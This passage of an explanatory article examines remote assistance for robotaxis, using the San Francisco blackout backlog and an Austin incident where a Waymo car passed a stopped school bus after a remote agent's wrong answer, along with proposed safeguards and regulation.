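| 10 | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

If the power came back after ten minutes, the agents would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog, because they could answer only 40 backlogged questions a minute while keeping up with ordinary ones.

The backlog would grow more slowly than this because waiting cars don't reach new signals, but much of the fleet would be standing still. Stuck cars can also make the agents' work harder. If congestion raised the average time per answer from 30 to 45 seconds, 70 agents could answer only 93 questions a minute, fewer than arrive each minute on an ordinary day.

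A company that looked only at average load would not foresee this surge, because an hour of it adds just 6,000 questions to the roughly 53 million that the fleet sends in a year, or about 0.01%. Planning for chance variation doesn't help much either. If the cars sent questions independently, more than 140 would arrive in a single minute only about once every 11 days. But the questions aren't independent in a blackout, because hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once. Coding agents could cause a similar surge if one security team approved requests for a whole company and a shared login service failed.

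The same rule for asking can be harmless in a small fleet. With 100 cars in the city instead of 800, the blackout would have added 12 or 13 questions a minute, which the agents could easily have answered. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, though, because whether questions are answered in time depends on both the software's rule for asking and how many agents the company has on duty.

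### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask fewer questions. In the invented example, stopping the extra questions after two minutes would leave a backlog of 120 cars, which the agents could clear in three minutes. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March that cars in such an outage no longer need to contact an agent at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

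This change is sensible because one message to the fleet replaces hundreds of nearly identical answers. It also removes the human check from each crossing. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can manage without that check, but Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings followed an agent's confirmation.

The remedy also suits a problem the company has already seen. San Francisco's agencies worry that after a major earthquake, cars might meet broken roads, fires and evacuation routes on the same afternoon. No single message could answer all the resulting questions. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a system to handle the most urgent problems first, but it declined to say when it would have more capacity. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wants Waymo to have a much larger workforce to call on in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

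A company can also reduce the number of questions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its agents are and makes fewer cars available when the agents are overloaded. That limits how far a backlog can grow, though cars already carrying passengers still have to finish their trips. The company could also raise the threshold for asking as the queue lengthens, as Saketos and colleagues do for language models. This would work faster, but the cars would make more doubtful decisions alone during an emergency.

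### A wrong answer in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary record by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

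After three other vehicles drove past the bus, the Waymo car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

The car had stopped correctly and broke the law only after it asked for help. A system that stayed stopped without asking would have done better in this case.

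It is not known why the agent answered "No". The headline of *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, attributes a finding of human error to the board, but the board's record gives no probable cause. The agent may have overlooked the signals, seen a poor image or misread the question. The prompt also combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

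The agent's error seems unlikely to have come from lacking an American driving licence or from seeing outdated images over a slow connection, both of which Markey's office asks about. Waymo requires all its agents to hold a licence, the agent was in Michigan, and the median delay from American centres is 150 milliseconds. The bus stood there long enough for four other vehicles to pass before the agent replied, so the scene would hardly have changed in a fraction of a second.

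Later investigations haven't settled the matter. Talk1370 reports that the board added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its inquiry. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a review of 2,895 Waymo cars. It is examining whether a software update that Waymo finished installing in November 2025 properly fixed a defect that could make cars pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and the regulator is still looking for their causes. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026). The number of incidents that involved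 an agent's answer isn't public.

### Checking the answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", and Waymo says it tests every software release to confirm that its cars refuse unsafe paths. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

A car's ability to reject human advice helps mainly when the car can detect the problem itself. For example, it can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it detects the cyclist. It is much less able to reject an answer to a question it asked because it could not determine the answer, such as whether the signals were active.

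A second check could still help, and it doesn't have to apply equally to both answers. An agent who wrongly says that a bus's signals are active delays the car by perhaps half a minute, while one who wrongly says they are off sends it past children who may be crossing the road. The car could therefore act on a "yes" at once, but act on a "no" only if a second agent agreed or if its own cameras showed no sign of red lights or a stop arm. Letting agents answer "can't tell" would also help, provided the car then stayed where it was.

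Two agents are less reliable than they may appear. Suppose each wrongly answers "no" for 2% of buses with active signals. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong for only 0.04% of buses, or one in 2,500. But if a bad camera angle or a confusing question leads both to miss the signals on 1% of buses, the second check cuts errors only by about half. The second check would work better if that agent saw a different image or answered a plainer question, such as whether the stop arm is out.

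Second answers also take up agents' time. If one question in ten needed a second answer, the 70 agents in the earlier example could handle 127 new questions a minute instead of 140. In a surge, cars would have to wait longer or go without the second answer. This is a good reason to use second answers only for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

### When is it safe to wait?

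Cars in both Austin and San Francisco were waiting for an answer. Staying put was the safe default in Austin, but in San Francisco the cars that stayed put blocked an ambulance. A rule that cars should stop when uncertain isn't enough, because how safe it is to wait depends on where the car is and how long the answer takes.

A car that pauses at a dark traffic signal for five seconds does little harm, but one that stands there for four minutes blocks the street and perhaps other robotaxis. A default that works at normal answer times can therefore fail when there is a backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has long wanted the industry to set a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. He writes that if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't,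 it arguably doesn't belong among cars that need no human backup.

Other companies describe defaults that do more than stop the vehicle. Aurora says its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers them. Zoox's cars can pull over by themselves, and Waymo says its cars can find a place to park if they lose contact with the agents. During the blackout, however, most of Waymo's agents were presumably still connected and just slow to answer, and there is less reason for a car to park when an answer could arrive at any moment.

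A time limit would deal with this. A car that had waited 15 seconds at a dark signal could go ahead under the four-way-stop rule or turn off and look for somewhere to park. Both options carry risk, because going ahead relies on the uncertain judgement that prompted the question, and a crowded street may have nowhere to park. Asking earlier would avoid some of the waiting. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that sends its question 150 metres before the intersection has 15 seconds to receive an answer without stopping.

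Smith also points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free them in a particular order. Answering questions in the order they arrive would then waste time on cars that are still blocked.

When a car is stuck in a bad place, the last resort is to let a person move it. Tesla lets its agents take direct control of an almost stationary car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Specially trained Waymo agents can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo says it has used the tool only in training. Both methods can clear a lane without a tow truck, but they occupy an agent for much longer than a yes-or-no question does.

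### Would rules on remote assistance help?

Waymo's best argument is its crash record. By the company's own count, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. That figure reflects both the cars' driving and the agents' advice, so it is good evidence that the combination works in ordinary driving. But it leaves out delays to ambulances, and a few bad hours barely affect an average over so many miles.

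Waymo also points to a 2025 audit in which the certification company TÜV SÜD observed training and daily operations and confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's best practice. Waymo doesn't say whether the auditors examined how the agents would cope with a surge.

Markey's office criticises Waymo for basing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in American road rules and gives the most complex tasks only to staff in the United States. The one wrong answer that investigators have described in detail came from an agent in Michigan, though it is still reasonable to want agents who have driven under the rules they advise on.

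The office is also concerned about transmission delays, which averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way, depending on the company. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies answer that the car handles everything urgent itself, which probably does make the delay less important. In the invented surge, a car waits more than four minutes for an answer, and cutting the delay from 250 to 150 milliseconds each way would save a fifth of a second per round trip.

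Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and plans a bill with standards for agents' location, qualifications and transmission delays, along with reporting requirements, which look the most useful part. The number of requests matters for judging whether 70 agents are enough, though Waymo argues that it is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests alone, and that publishing it would help competitors. Regulators would also need to know how long the slowest answers take, how often answers are wrong, and how many questions arrive in the busiest minutes.

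San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to make data on stopped cars public. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many of its cars had stalled in the blackout, calling the number a trade secret (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It published the total three weeks later. In February the city still didn't know where the cars had stopped or for how long, information it needs to keep ambulance routes clear in future.
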